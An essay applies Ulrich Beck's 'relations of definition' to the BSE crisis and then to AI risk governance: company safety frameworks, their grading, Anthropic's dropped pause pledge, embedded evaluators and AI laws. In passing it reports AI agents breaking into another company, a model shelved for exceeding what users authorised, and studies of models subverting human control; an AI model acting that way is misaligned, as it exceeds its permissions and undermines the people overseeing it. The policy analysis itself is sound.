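# Relations of definition: who decides what counts as a technological risk, from Ulrich Beck to AI

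## Beck's concept of relations of definition

In the sociology of risk, "relations of definition" are the rules, institutions and capacities that determine how a society identifies a danger, what it accepts as proof, whom it holds responsible and who receives compensation. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck developed the idea in the 1980s, when West Germans were arguing about nuclear power, dying forests and pesticide residues in food, and he kept revising it until his death in January 2015. He held that whoever controls these rules has power over everyone who must live with the danger, and he compared this to the power Karl Marx ascribed to factory owners.

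Beck taught in Münster, Bamberg and, from 1992, Munich. *Risk Society*, the book that made his name, came out in German in 1986. According to Rasborg's *Ulrich Beck* (2021), it has been translated more than 25 times. Beck's later concept of relations of definition builds on the account in *Risk Society* of what is new about modern dangers.

In *World at Risk*, the text of a lecture he gave in Seoul in March 2008, Beck separates danger, which nature causes, from risk, which presupposes a human decision. An earthquake is a danger and a reactor accident is a risk, though he often writes "danger" for both. He also uses "risk" for a catastrophe that people anticipate, as distinct from one that has happened. In his account, modern risks are unintended side effects of the ordinary success of science and industry.

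Most of these side effects are also impossible to see, smell or taste. Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of *Risk Society*, repeats a report that sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century choked on the fumes rather than drowning. People could tell that the river was foul without a laboratory. He contrasts this with a nursing mother in a Munich flat whose milk may contain pesticide residues that she cannot detect herself. Somebody has to measure the residue, connect it with a chemical company and with farmers under pressure to overfertilise, and judge that the amount is too much. The causal connection has to be inferred because it cannot be observed directly, and the judgement depends on how people wish to live as well as on chemistry. Rules govern whose measurement, inference and judgement count.

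Beck's best small example is a 1985 report by West Germany's Council of Experts on Environmental Issues, which described the population's exposure to lead as "not dangerous on average". The next sentence of the report mentioned dangerous concentrations in some children living near industrial emitters. Beck replies that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. The Council's chemistry was sound, but it chose to ask about the average, which left those children out of its main finding.

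The last step in Beck's argument is that the rules date from an earlier period. *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, an article on the political economy of risk, lists the three periods of his history as pre-industrial, industrial and risk society, and the rules come from the industrial one. Beck draws here on the French historian of insurance François Ewald, who observed that a given mine or factory has a fairly constant rate of injuries from year to year, whoever works there. An insurer can therefore price the injuries, a court can find the employer responsible and the victim can receive money. Beck argues that this arrangement fails with newer hazards for three reasons: their causes and effects spread across borders and generations, nobody can calculate their consequences, and money cannot make up for what they destroy. His usual example is nuclear plants, which he calls uninsurable. That is too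 strong, since insurers do cover reactors up to limits set by law, but nobody insures the damage beyond those limits.

### From *Gegengifte* to *The Metamorphosis of the World*

The idea is already present in *Risk Society* (1986), where Beck calls the mass media and the scientific and legal professions "key social and political positions" because they are in charge of defining risks. He developed it into a theory in *Gegengifte* ("Antidotes", 1988), published in English in 1995 as *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*.

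The book grew out of a quarrel with Niklas Luhmann, another leading German social theorist, who in 1986 had published a study of how modern society deals with ecological problems. According to Beck's *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), Luhmann saw society as a set of separate systems, each able to handle a problem only in its own terms: the economy in prices, politics in majorities, law in guilt and science in truth. On this view, a danger that fits none of these terms does not exist for any of the systems, and the protesters who insist on it are only making noise. Beck mocked this position with the slogan "Silence decontaminates!" He accepted much of Luhmann's diagnosis but drew the opposite conclusion, that the systems are at fault if they cannot register the dangers they jointly produce.

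Beck called the resulting state of affairs organised irresponsibility, a phrase that appears in the title of the third chapter of *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*. Everyone has some duties, but they are spread out so that nobody answers for the whole. His 1986 example is contaminated soil. Farmers spread the chemicals, but European farm policy pushes them to overproduce. The authorities could ban the chemicals but instead license them, with scientists' support. The scientists and politicians can point out that they do not till the soil. A court that demands one identifiable culprit for one identifiable injury will find none, and the pollution goes on lawfully.

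Beck calls the rules that allow this the relations of definition. In the 1995 English edition he says that they govern decisions about "data, knowledge, proofs, culprits and compensation". He is not much more precise anywhere in the book, and the term covers a statute, a laboratory's habits and a newspaper's choice of headline. A concept this broad can seem to explain any outcome, so it is useful only when someone specifies which rule, held by whom, settled which question.

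Beck moved some way towards that in *World at Risk* (German 2007, English 2009). Its second chapter, "Relations of Definition as Relations of Domination", is about who has the authority to decide whether something counts as a risk. By then he was writing about climate change, terrorism and financial crises as well as chemicals, so the rules include those between states. In the Seoul lecture, from the same period, Beck gives his most usable statement of the concept, a set of questions to ask about any hazard. In the 2009 article he adds that people seldom notice the rules while nothing goes wrong, but each new catastrophe revives the memory of earlier ones and makes the rules themselves a political issue. He goes on from this to call for the rules to be democratised.

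Beck died before finishing *The Metamorphosis of the World* (2016), and his wife and frequent co-author, Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim, completed it with John Thompson and Albert Gröber. In a 2018 review article with the same title, Mythen finds the relations of definition still central to the book, which pays more attention than Beck's earlier work to how media make a threat meaningful to people. Beck had mostly described how institutions hide dangers, but he now argued that a global threat can also change what people regard as right, a process he called emancipatory catastrophism. In his account, Americans could no longer overlook how unequally the flood had struck after Hurricane Katrina. Mythen doubts that this shift in perception did anything measurable to redistribute wealth or security. His doubt seems fair, since people may come to see a risk differently while the rules about proof and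 compensation stay the same.

### The analogy with Marx

In his Seoul lecture, Beck says that relations of definition are to risk society what relations of production were to Marx's account of capitalism, and that both are relations of domination.

For Marx, producing anything takes means of production, such as land, machines and raw materials. A few people own these, and most people must sell their labour to them to live. Ownership therefore gives the owners command over other people's work and a claim on part of what it yields. The exchange of work for wages looks free because the property law that makes it unequal stays in the background.

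Establishing that something is dangerous also takes means. Beck speaks of the "sensory organs" of science, meaning theories, experiments and measuring instruments. One can add access to the suspect substance and the data on it, professional standing, and the right to appear before a regulator or a court. Control over these means corresponds to ownership, and usually takes the form of a licence, a credential, a trade secret or a seat on a committee. People without such control are in the worker's position. The mother in Munich depends on toxicologists to tell her about her own body, much as the worker depends on an employer for a wage, and she has little say in what they look for. Those who have control gain what Beck describes as the power to divert the hazards of their own decisions onto others. This inequality is also hard to see, because when the rules require strict proof of harm and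 nobody has the means to supply it, the absence of proof is treated as safety.

The comparison works fairly well so far. It explains why better information alone would not satisfy Beck. If the problem is who controls the means of finding out about risks, a company changes nothing important by publishing more information. It also explains why he thought the rules had to be "politically transformed", which he admitted was a Herculean task.

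But Beck's account of how risks differ from wealth gives several reasons not to push the analogy with Marx's relations of production too far. People own wealth and try to get more of it, but they are afflicted by risks and try to get rid of them, so there is no class of owners accumulating risk. Risks also have what he calls a boomerang effect, in which they harm the people who produce them. A factory owner does not become poor by underpaying workers, but he breathes the same polluted air as they do, and the poison may make his land lose its value. Beck says plainly that some people suffer more than others, but the line between those who produce risks and those who suffer from them is less clear than the line between owner and worker.

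Class and risk positions also differ in how people come to know that they occupy them. Beck accepts Marx's dictum that being determines consciousness for class positions, but reverses it for risk positions, where consciousness determines being. A hungry worker needs no theory to know that he is hungry. Someone exposed to a carcinogen may feel well for twenty years and learn that she belongs to an exposed group only when an expert tells her, so even resistance to the experts needs experts. Rasborg adds that, politically, Beck has no equivalent of the proletariat, because everyone is affected and so no particular class can lead the way out.

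Perhaps the most serious difficulty with the analogy to Marx is that definitional power, the ability to get institutions to act on one's own account of a risk, can change hands far more easily than a factory can. In *Risk Society* every interested party fights with risk definitions, and the nuclear industry can defend its reactors by dramatising the risk to the climate. One of Beck's later examples shows how little capital the fight may require. A small environmental group in Westphalia with access to the press campaigned against a planned nuclear power station at Belene in Bulgaria and protested outside Deutsche Bank. Deutsche Bank and HypoVereinsbank withdrew their financing, saying expressly that they did so because of the risk to their reputation and not because of any judgement about the plant. This case is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the analogy, which is safer as a prompt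 to ask who controls the rules than as a prediction that the owners of capital always will.

### Four clusters of questions, and mad cow disease

Beck's lecture divides the concept into four clusters of questions, and the British experience of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) illustrates each one. BSE is a fatal brain disease that government vets identified in British cattle in November 1986. It spread because feed manufacturers put the rendered remains of cattle into cattle feed. This was a commercial decision, which makes BSE a risk in Beck's sense. Nobody could see or taste the infectious agent in beef. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, ministers announced that eating it had probably given people a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. Fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of this variant, far fewer than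 some scientists then feared.

The first cluster of questions concerns who determines how hazardous a product is, whether responsibility lies with those who produce the risk, those who benefit from it or those it may harm, and what part the various publics play. In Britain the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, which was responsible for both the prosperity of farming and the safety of food, had the most say. It took advice from a working party of four scientists under the zoologist Richard Southwood, who reported in 1989 that harm to humans was most unlikely but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. The warning got much less attention than the judgement. The public's role was to be reassured, most memorably in 1990, when the minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras. Responsibility was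 scattered, as one would expect under organised irresponsibility, since the renderers, feed makers and farmers had all been trading lawfully.

Beck next asks what kinds of knowledge and ignorance are involved, who sets the norms for recognising cause and effect, and who has the right to demand information from whom. Southwood's group reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease that had been present in British sheep for more than two centuries without any known harm to people. The analogy was sensible, but it was also a choice of causal norm, because it made harmlessness the expected outcome. Ignorance mattered just as much, because such diseases can incubate for many years and the lack of human cases in 1990 was therefore little evidence of safety. The ministry held the animals, the tissue and the records. The public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in October 2000, found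 that officials had restricted what government vets could disclose about the new disease in the first half of 1987, so outside scientists who had not heard of it could hardly ask for data.

Beck's third question is what counts as proof when all the knowledge is contested and probabilistic. For most of the decade ministers treated the lack of evidence that beef harmed people as a reason to call it safe. The burden of proof fell on those who suspected otherwise, and the only evidence that could meet it was human illness, which would appear years after exposure, too late to help the people who fell ill. This changed in 1996, after a cluster of ten cases in unusually young patients with a distinctive pattern of brain damage. The government's advisory committee had no direct demonstration that the disease had passed from cattle to people, but it called exposure to BSE the most likely explanation,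 and ministers acted on that. Relying on what was most likely would have changed little earlier on, since in 1989 most experts thought transmission unlikely. The outcome might have been different if ministers had been required to consider how bad an error would be as well as how probable.

The last cluster covers who decides on compensation for those harmed, how a call for precaution takes effect, and how far the people most exposed help to write the rules. From August 1988 the government paid farmers half the value of each animal confirmed as having the disease, and from February 1990 it paid the full value. Families of the people who died waited until after the Phillips report for a compensation scheme. The law already covered the loss of cattle, but it had no category for a death that might have been caused by a meal eaten ten years earlier.

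The government's record on precaution is mixed. It banned the suspect feed in July 1988, and in November 1989 it banned the cattle organs most likely to be infectious from human food, before anyone had shown harm to people. These measures probably saved many lives. But ministers kept telling shoppers, who had no part in these decisions, that there was nothing to fear. Some abattoirs applied the organ ban carelessly, which is easier to understand given that officials presented it as unnecessary.

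Beck also wants each question asked at three levels: within states, between states and globally. The BSE case supports this approach. After the European Commission declared British beef safe to export again in 1999, the French and German governments still held back. The authorities were judging the same meat but disagreed about what would count as enough proof.

### Those who take risks and those who receive them

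All four clusters involve a division between the people who decide on risks and the people who bear them. A risk presupposes a decision and therefore a decision-maker, and Beck infers a "radical asymmetry" between those who take risks, define them and profit from them, and those to whom the risks are assigned. The second group had no part in the decision and may die as a result of it. In the 2009 article he goes further and claims that this conflict is part of the concept of risk itself. The same reactor, loan or pesticide is an opportunity to the people who chose it and a threat to the people who did not, and anyone who asks what the risk is without asking "for whom" has already taken a side. His constructivist language leaves open how far a risk exists apart from anyone's definition of it.

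Vocabulary can help decide which harms count. Beck's example is the phrase "collateral damage" in the Iraq War, which classes dead civilians as a side effect of a decision about something else and so leaves them out of the assessment of that decision. "Side effect" works the same way in industry, and Beck bitterly calls the people affected "living side effects". Many of them cannot object even in principle, because they live in countries whose governments keep quiet about the danger in exchange for investment, or because they are not yet born.

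Beck writes as if one group takes a risk, defines it and profits from it, but in the BSE case these roles were partly separate. Feed manufacturers and renderers profited from the feed, a ministry defined the risk, and farmers benefited from cheap feed but also lost cattle to the disease. The asymmetry remained, because the people who ate the beef were on the losing side of all these relations. Whether the producers of a given risk also control its definition therefore has to be investigated case by case, and the term "relations of definition" is more useful as a name for that question than as an answer to it.

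The dispute over artificial intelligence has at least five parties. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models, test their own systems and publish their own policies on severe risks. Public institutes and legislators include the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and the lawmakers behind the European Union's AI Act. Researchers on catastrophic risk, whose field is often called AI safety, study how highly capable systems might cause mass death or comparable damage, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Researchers on present harms, whose field is often called AI ethics, study what existing systems already do to people, for instance when an employer or a public office relies on software that discriminates. Finally, the publics (Beck uses the plural) are the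 people who use these systems, work beside them or are subject to decisions made with them, and who mostly have no part in building or testing them.

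## The case for letting developers define the risks of their own systems

Of the five parties to the dispute over AI, the frontier developers already hold most of what Beck says people need to establish that something is dangerous. They own the models and the computers that run them, keep the test results, and employ many of the people who can interpret those results. Somebody has to define the risks now, and the developers argue from these advantages that, for the moment, nobody else can do it as well or as fast.

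The argument that developers know their systems best is strongest for dangers that arise before a product exists. Outside testers have often seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such late tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Risks also depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo concluded that outside evaluators need to work inside companies, but a developer could draw on the same evidence to argue that its own staff must make the first assessment.

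Another argument is that AI develops faster than political institutions act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares these institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that models went in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

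Anthropic's revisions to its framework give this argument some support. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and it admits several misjudgements in the change log of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In 2024 it concluded that one of its danger signs, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt on its own, did not require stricter safeguards at the level it had first set. It also dropped a fixed sixfold testing margin because the science of testing was too immature to support one. If either rule had been law, a parliament would probably have needed years to repeal it.

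Developers who are free to correct their own rules can just as easily loosen them. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It deserves credit for publishing this, but it responded to the lateness by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

Finally, developers can act on suspicion alone. In the BSE affair, officials reassured the public for years while they waited for evidence of harm. A company that distrusts its own model can withhold it without proof from anyone, and can stop a training run the same day.

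These arguments show what developers are able to do, but not whether they will do it when a release is worth billions of dollars. Anthropic itself treats letting developers define their own risks as second best. It writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. Until such bodies exist, the companies offer their own frontier safety frameworks.

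### How a framework works, step by step

A company writes a framework to decide in advance how it will respond to a dangerous test result. Anthropic's treatment of biological and chemical weapons is a good example.

Anthropic begins with a list limited to catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It then sets a threshold for each risk. For known kinds of weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

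Next, staff test whether a model has reached that point. Anthropic used to fix the tests in advance. In 2024 it began requiring an argument that a model was still far enough from the threshold, because it thought fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early. The 2026 policy leaves the choice of evidence even more open.

A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards. For known weapons, these include software that screens users' questions and the model's answers, controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

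Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar dangers, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

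In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding "jailbreaks" (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with rewards programmes that ran between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October, nearly three months early. The result may well be sound, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome.

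### Three companies, three lists

OpenAI and Google DeepMind build their frameworks in much the same way. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The table compares those texts with Anthropic's policy of July 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment (exploratory) |
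| How severe | "Most severe" harms; for novel weapons, events on the scale of Covid-19 or worse | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Harm at "severe scale", with no figure |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Governance bodies within Google |
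| Added | Risk Reports, a safety roadmap, provision for outside review (2026) | Room to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them (2025) | Harmful manipulation; wider rules on misalignment (2025) |
| Removed | Pledge to pause without adequate safeguards (2026) | Persuasion as a tracked risk; the "low" and "medium" levels (2025) | Autonomy as a separate category (2025) |

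Within about five months of each other, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks and Google DeepMind added a closely related risk, harmful manipulation, to its own. No scientific finding from those months explains the difference. OpenAI had decided that a tracked risk must, among other things, cause harm suddenly or irreversibly, and said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules. A harm that builds up slowly over millions of conversations has trouble meeting that test, however large it becomes. OpenAI's choice of criterion left out a possible harm, as the choice of an average did in the German report on lead.

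Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, though both its rivals track them. None of the three lists of thresholds includes harms such as discrimination. Anthropic says it deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects.

The companies do agree that their own caution may depend on that of others, so the least careful company can influence how much risk the rest accept. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position in February 2026.

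### What the graders found

In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used a standard adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Under that standard, a company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then pair measurable signs of danger with measurable safeguards, so that a model reaching a given level of capability requires a given level of protection. If the company cannot provide that protection, it should stop.

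The graders turned this into 65 weighted criteria under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored twelve companies on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and gave a quotation and a reason for each so that readers can check it.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on plans for finding unforeseen dangers. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive in charge of risk.

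There are reasons to discount these numbers. The graders scored what companies had written, not what they did. They rewarded the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and they admit that scoring involves judgement. They also took their standard from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the graders, so SaferAI was to some extent defining good practice and then marking companies against it. The nuclear and aviation industries have had decades of accidents to learn from, which is a reason to expect low scores from a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues concede.

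Most of these objections do not undermine one of their figures. A company that adopted the best practice of any of its peers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The benchmark here is only what some competitor has already put in writing, not the conduct of a nuclear operator. The gap was widest in governance, where the best available practices would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. The field's immaturity is a weaker excuse there, because a company can write down who may veto a release without any new science.

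The graders concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold those companies to account. Too many key passages contain phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so an outsider cannot predict what the company will do or later prove that it failed to do it. Anthropic's 34% was also for a policy that it rewrote two months later.

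### A dropped pledge and a shelved model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, summarised the new position as a refusal to halt a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

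Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model. The second is when it cannot yet make a strong argument for safety but has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can. The pledge therefore does not cover a close race against careless rivals, which is probably the case where a pause would matter most. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

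Anthropic argues that the danger comes from all developers together. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The argument has force, but it holds only if Anthropic reduces the danger by staying at the frontier more than it adds to it by racing. Anthropic itself judges whether that is true, and it has the most to gain from deciding that it is.

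Opinions of the change differ. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and so made future agreements among companies and governments harder. In a follow-up post, he calls the new text a plan of action and not a set of commitments. That description seems right, since the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, without outside consent.

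The new policy faced an early test in the autumn. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold, and the threshold requires a gain of about eighty-onefold in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

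Four months after that clarification, Anthropic reportedly declared that it had crossed a threshold of this kind. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) relays a report about the company's stock-market filing. The filing had stated that Anthropic might soon meet its threshold for accelerated AI development, and by 10 November the company had changed it to state that it had met the threshold. An AI system writes Techkoll's articles and an editor reviews them, so the report needs some caution. If it is accurate, Anthropic applied its definition when doing so was inconvenient, days before it sold shares to the public.

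On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on its successors. Amodei described the six-week training delay as a precaution, not a response to a security or safety risk. He called the delays costly, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped. One day's trading proves little, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that a company cannot afford to slow down alone.

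OpenAI's restraint came earlier. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. This example shows the developers' case at its strongest, because OpenAI's own staff found a fault that outsiders could hardly have looked for, and the company gave up a planned launch before anyone had to show that the fault had harmed a customer. By 17 November it had launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a headline on Techkoll. Only OpenAI could say whether seven weeks had been enough to fix the problem.

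Neither company's written rules were a good guide to its conduct. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and nine months later paused anyway. The developers' claim that they can act on a warning at once is well supported. Their claim that they will act whenever a warning deserves it has much less support, because the public hears about releases that a company stopped but seldom about warnings that it overrode. A pledge is valuable to outsiders because it lets them notice when a company overrides a warning.

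### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The obvious objection is that the companies are assessing their own systems. Just before Anthropic's stock-market debut, Techkoll reports, Max Tegmark, who chairs the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, accused the company's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling prospective investors that self-improving AI was their competitive edge. The claim about investors is his own, but the conflict of interest matters even if a company is sincere. An honest employee who has worked on a model for a year may find it easier to believe that an ambiguous result is harmless.

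In response, Amodei pledged in September 2026 that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Apollo Research welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

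Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and saying it would pay for the work. This was an odd choice. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, pointed out that the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of commercial tie. Anthropic's own policy bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports. The rule does not cover embedded evaluators, though the reasoning behind it seems to apply to them too.

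A much stronger arrangement followed in October. Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News relayed the terms from TechCrunch in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove material in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may disclose what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed. METR was then the only organisation in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

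Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against the company, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Banks get teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, he said, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still preferred the scheme to nothing. Bank inspectors also work for an authority that can order a bank to change course, whereas METR can only publish.

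OpenAI took until 16 November to sign agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months examining whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI sets the scope of the team's access, but has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

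Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary accord on outside auditing that it and five other companies had signed at the White House in late September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot is a step towards the full commitment. His criticism looks fair on the published terms, since a four-month project with limits that OpenAI sets gives noticeably less access than METR has at Anthropic.

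After about eleven weeks, Anthropic had largely kept its pledge, though one appointment was dubious, and OpenAI had kept part of its own. Both had given outsiders a better view of the evidence. Neither company's announced terms let an evaluator choose the list of risks, set a threshold or stop a release, and under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. On 30 November, Amodei went further and called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third-party organisations.

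## The case for public institutes and legislators

A company that defines the risks of its own product can change the definition when it becomes expensive to follow. A public agency earns nothing when a model goes on sale, so it has less reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably. Its rules can also bind every company, so none can use less careful rivals as an excuse.

California's legislators made a similar argument in September 2025, when they passed SB 53, the first American state law on catastrophic risk from AI. In the act's opening findings (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), they credited the major developers with publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but concluded that reporting had to be mandatory because not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Under the act, a large developer must comply with the framework it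 publishes, and must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic could still drop a pledge, as it did in February 2026, but it could no longer legally break one that remained in its published framework.

Legislators also change their definitions in public. An earlier version of California's SB 53, analysed by a State Assembly committee, defined a risk as catastrophic if it threatened more than 100 people. By September the threshold was 50, and TechNet, a technology trade group, formally opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. New York also lowered its threshold. The RAISE Act, as the State Senate first printed it, covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York's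 Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced New York's definition with California's. Fifty is as arbitrary as 100, but anyone can compare the drafts, and voters who dislike the result know whom to blame. OpenAI explained why it stopped tracking persuasion, but nobody outside the company had a vote on the decision.

Daniel Didech, who sponsored a similar Illinois bill, appealed to precedent. The Daily Herald quotes him as saying that governments built safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel rather than banning these technologies or leaving them alone.

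A public authority with no commercial stake in a technology may still have an economic one, which is a reason not to put the case too strongly. In the BSE affair, the ministry that judged the risk also had to look after the farmers. European officials have a similar double duty. The first objective of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is to improve the internal market and encourage the use of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

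### Risk and systemic risk in European law

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The definition has no minimum, so a modest harm that happens often can matter as much as a rare disaster.

Systemic risk is much narrower. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the definition is relative, and an older model can fall behind them without becoming safer.

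Capabilities are hard to measure, so legislators used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Under Article 51, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. The European Commission has estimated that training on this scale costs tens of millions of euros. The provider must notify the Commission, which can also designate models itself. A provider may contest the presumption but bears the burden of proof. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, it must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk.

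The Code of Practice turns this definition into a list. Its chairs and vice-chairs, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission appointed, and they spent nine months drafting the safety chapter while companies and campaigners argued over its contents. Developers who sign the Code must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
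- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

The developer decides which other risks are systemic. It first lists possible risks under five broad headings, including fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then considers their sources and their nature, such as whether they could arise quickly or would be hard to reverse. The examples it can draw on for the list include non-discrimination, privacy and the environment. Discriminatory bias appears again later, but only as a possible source of systemic risks. Developers must therefore consider discrimination, but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk.

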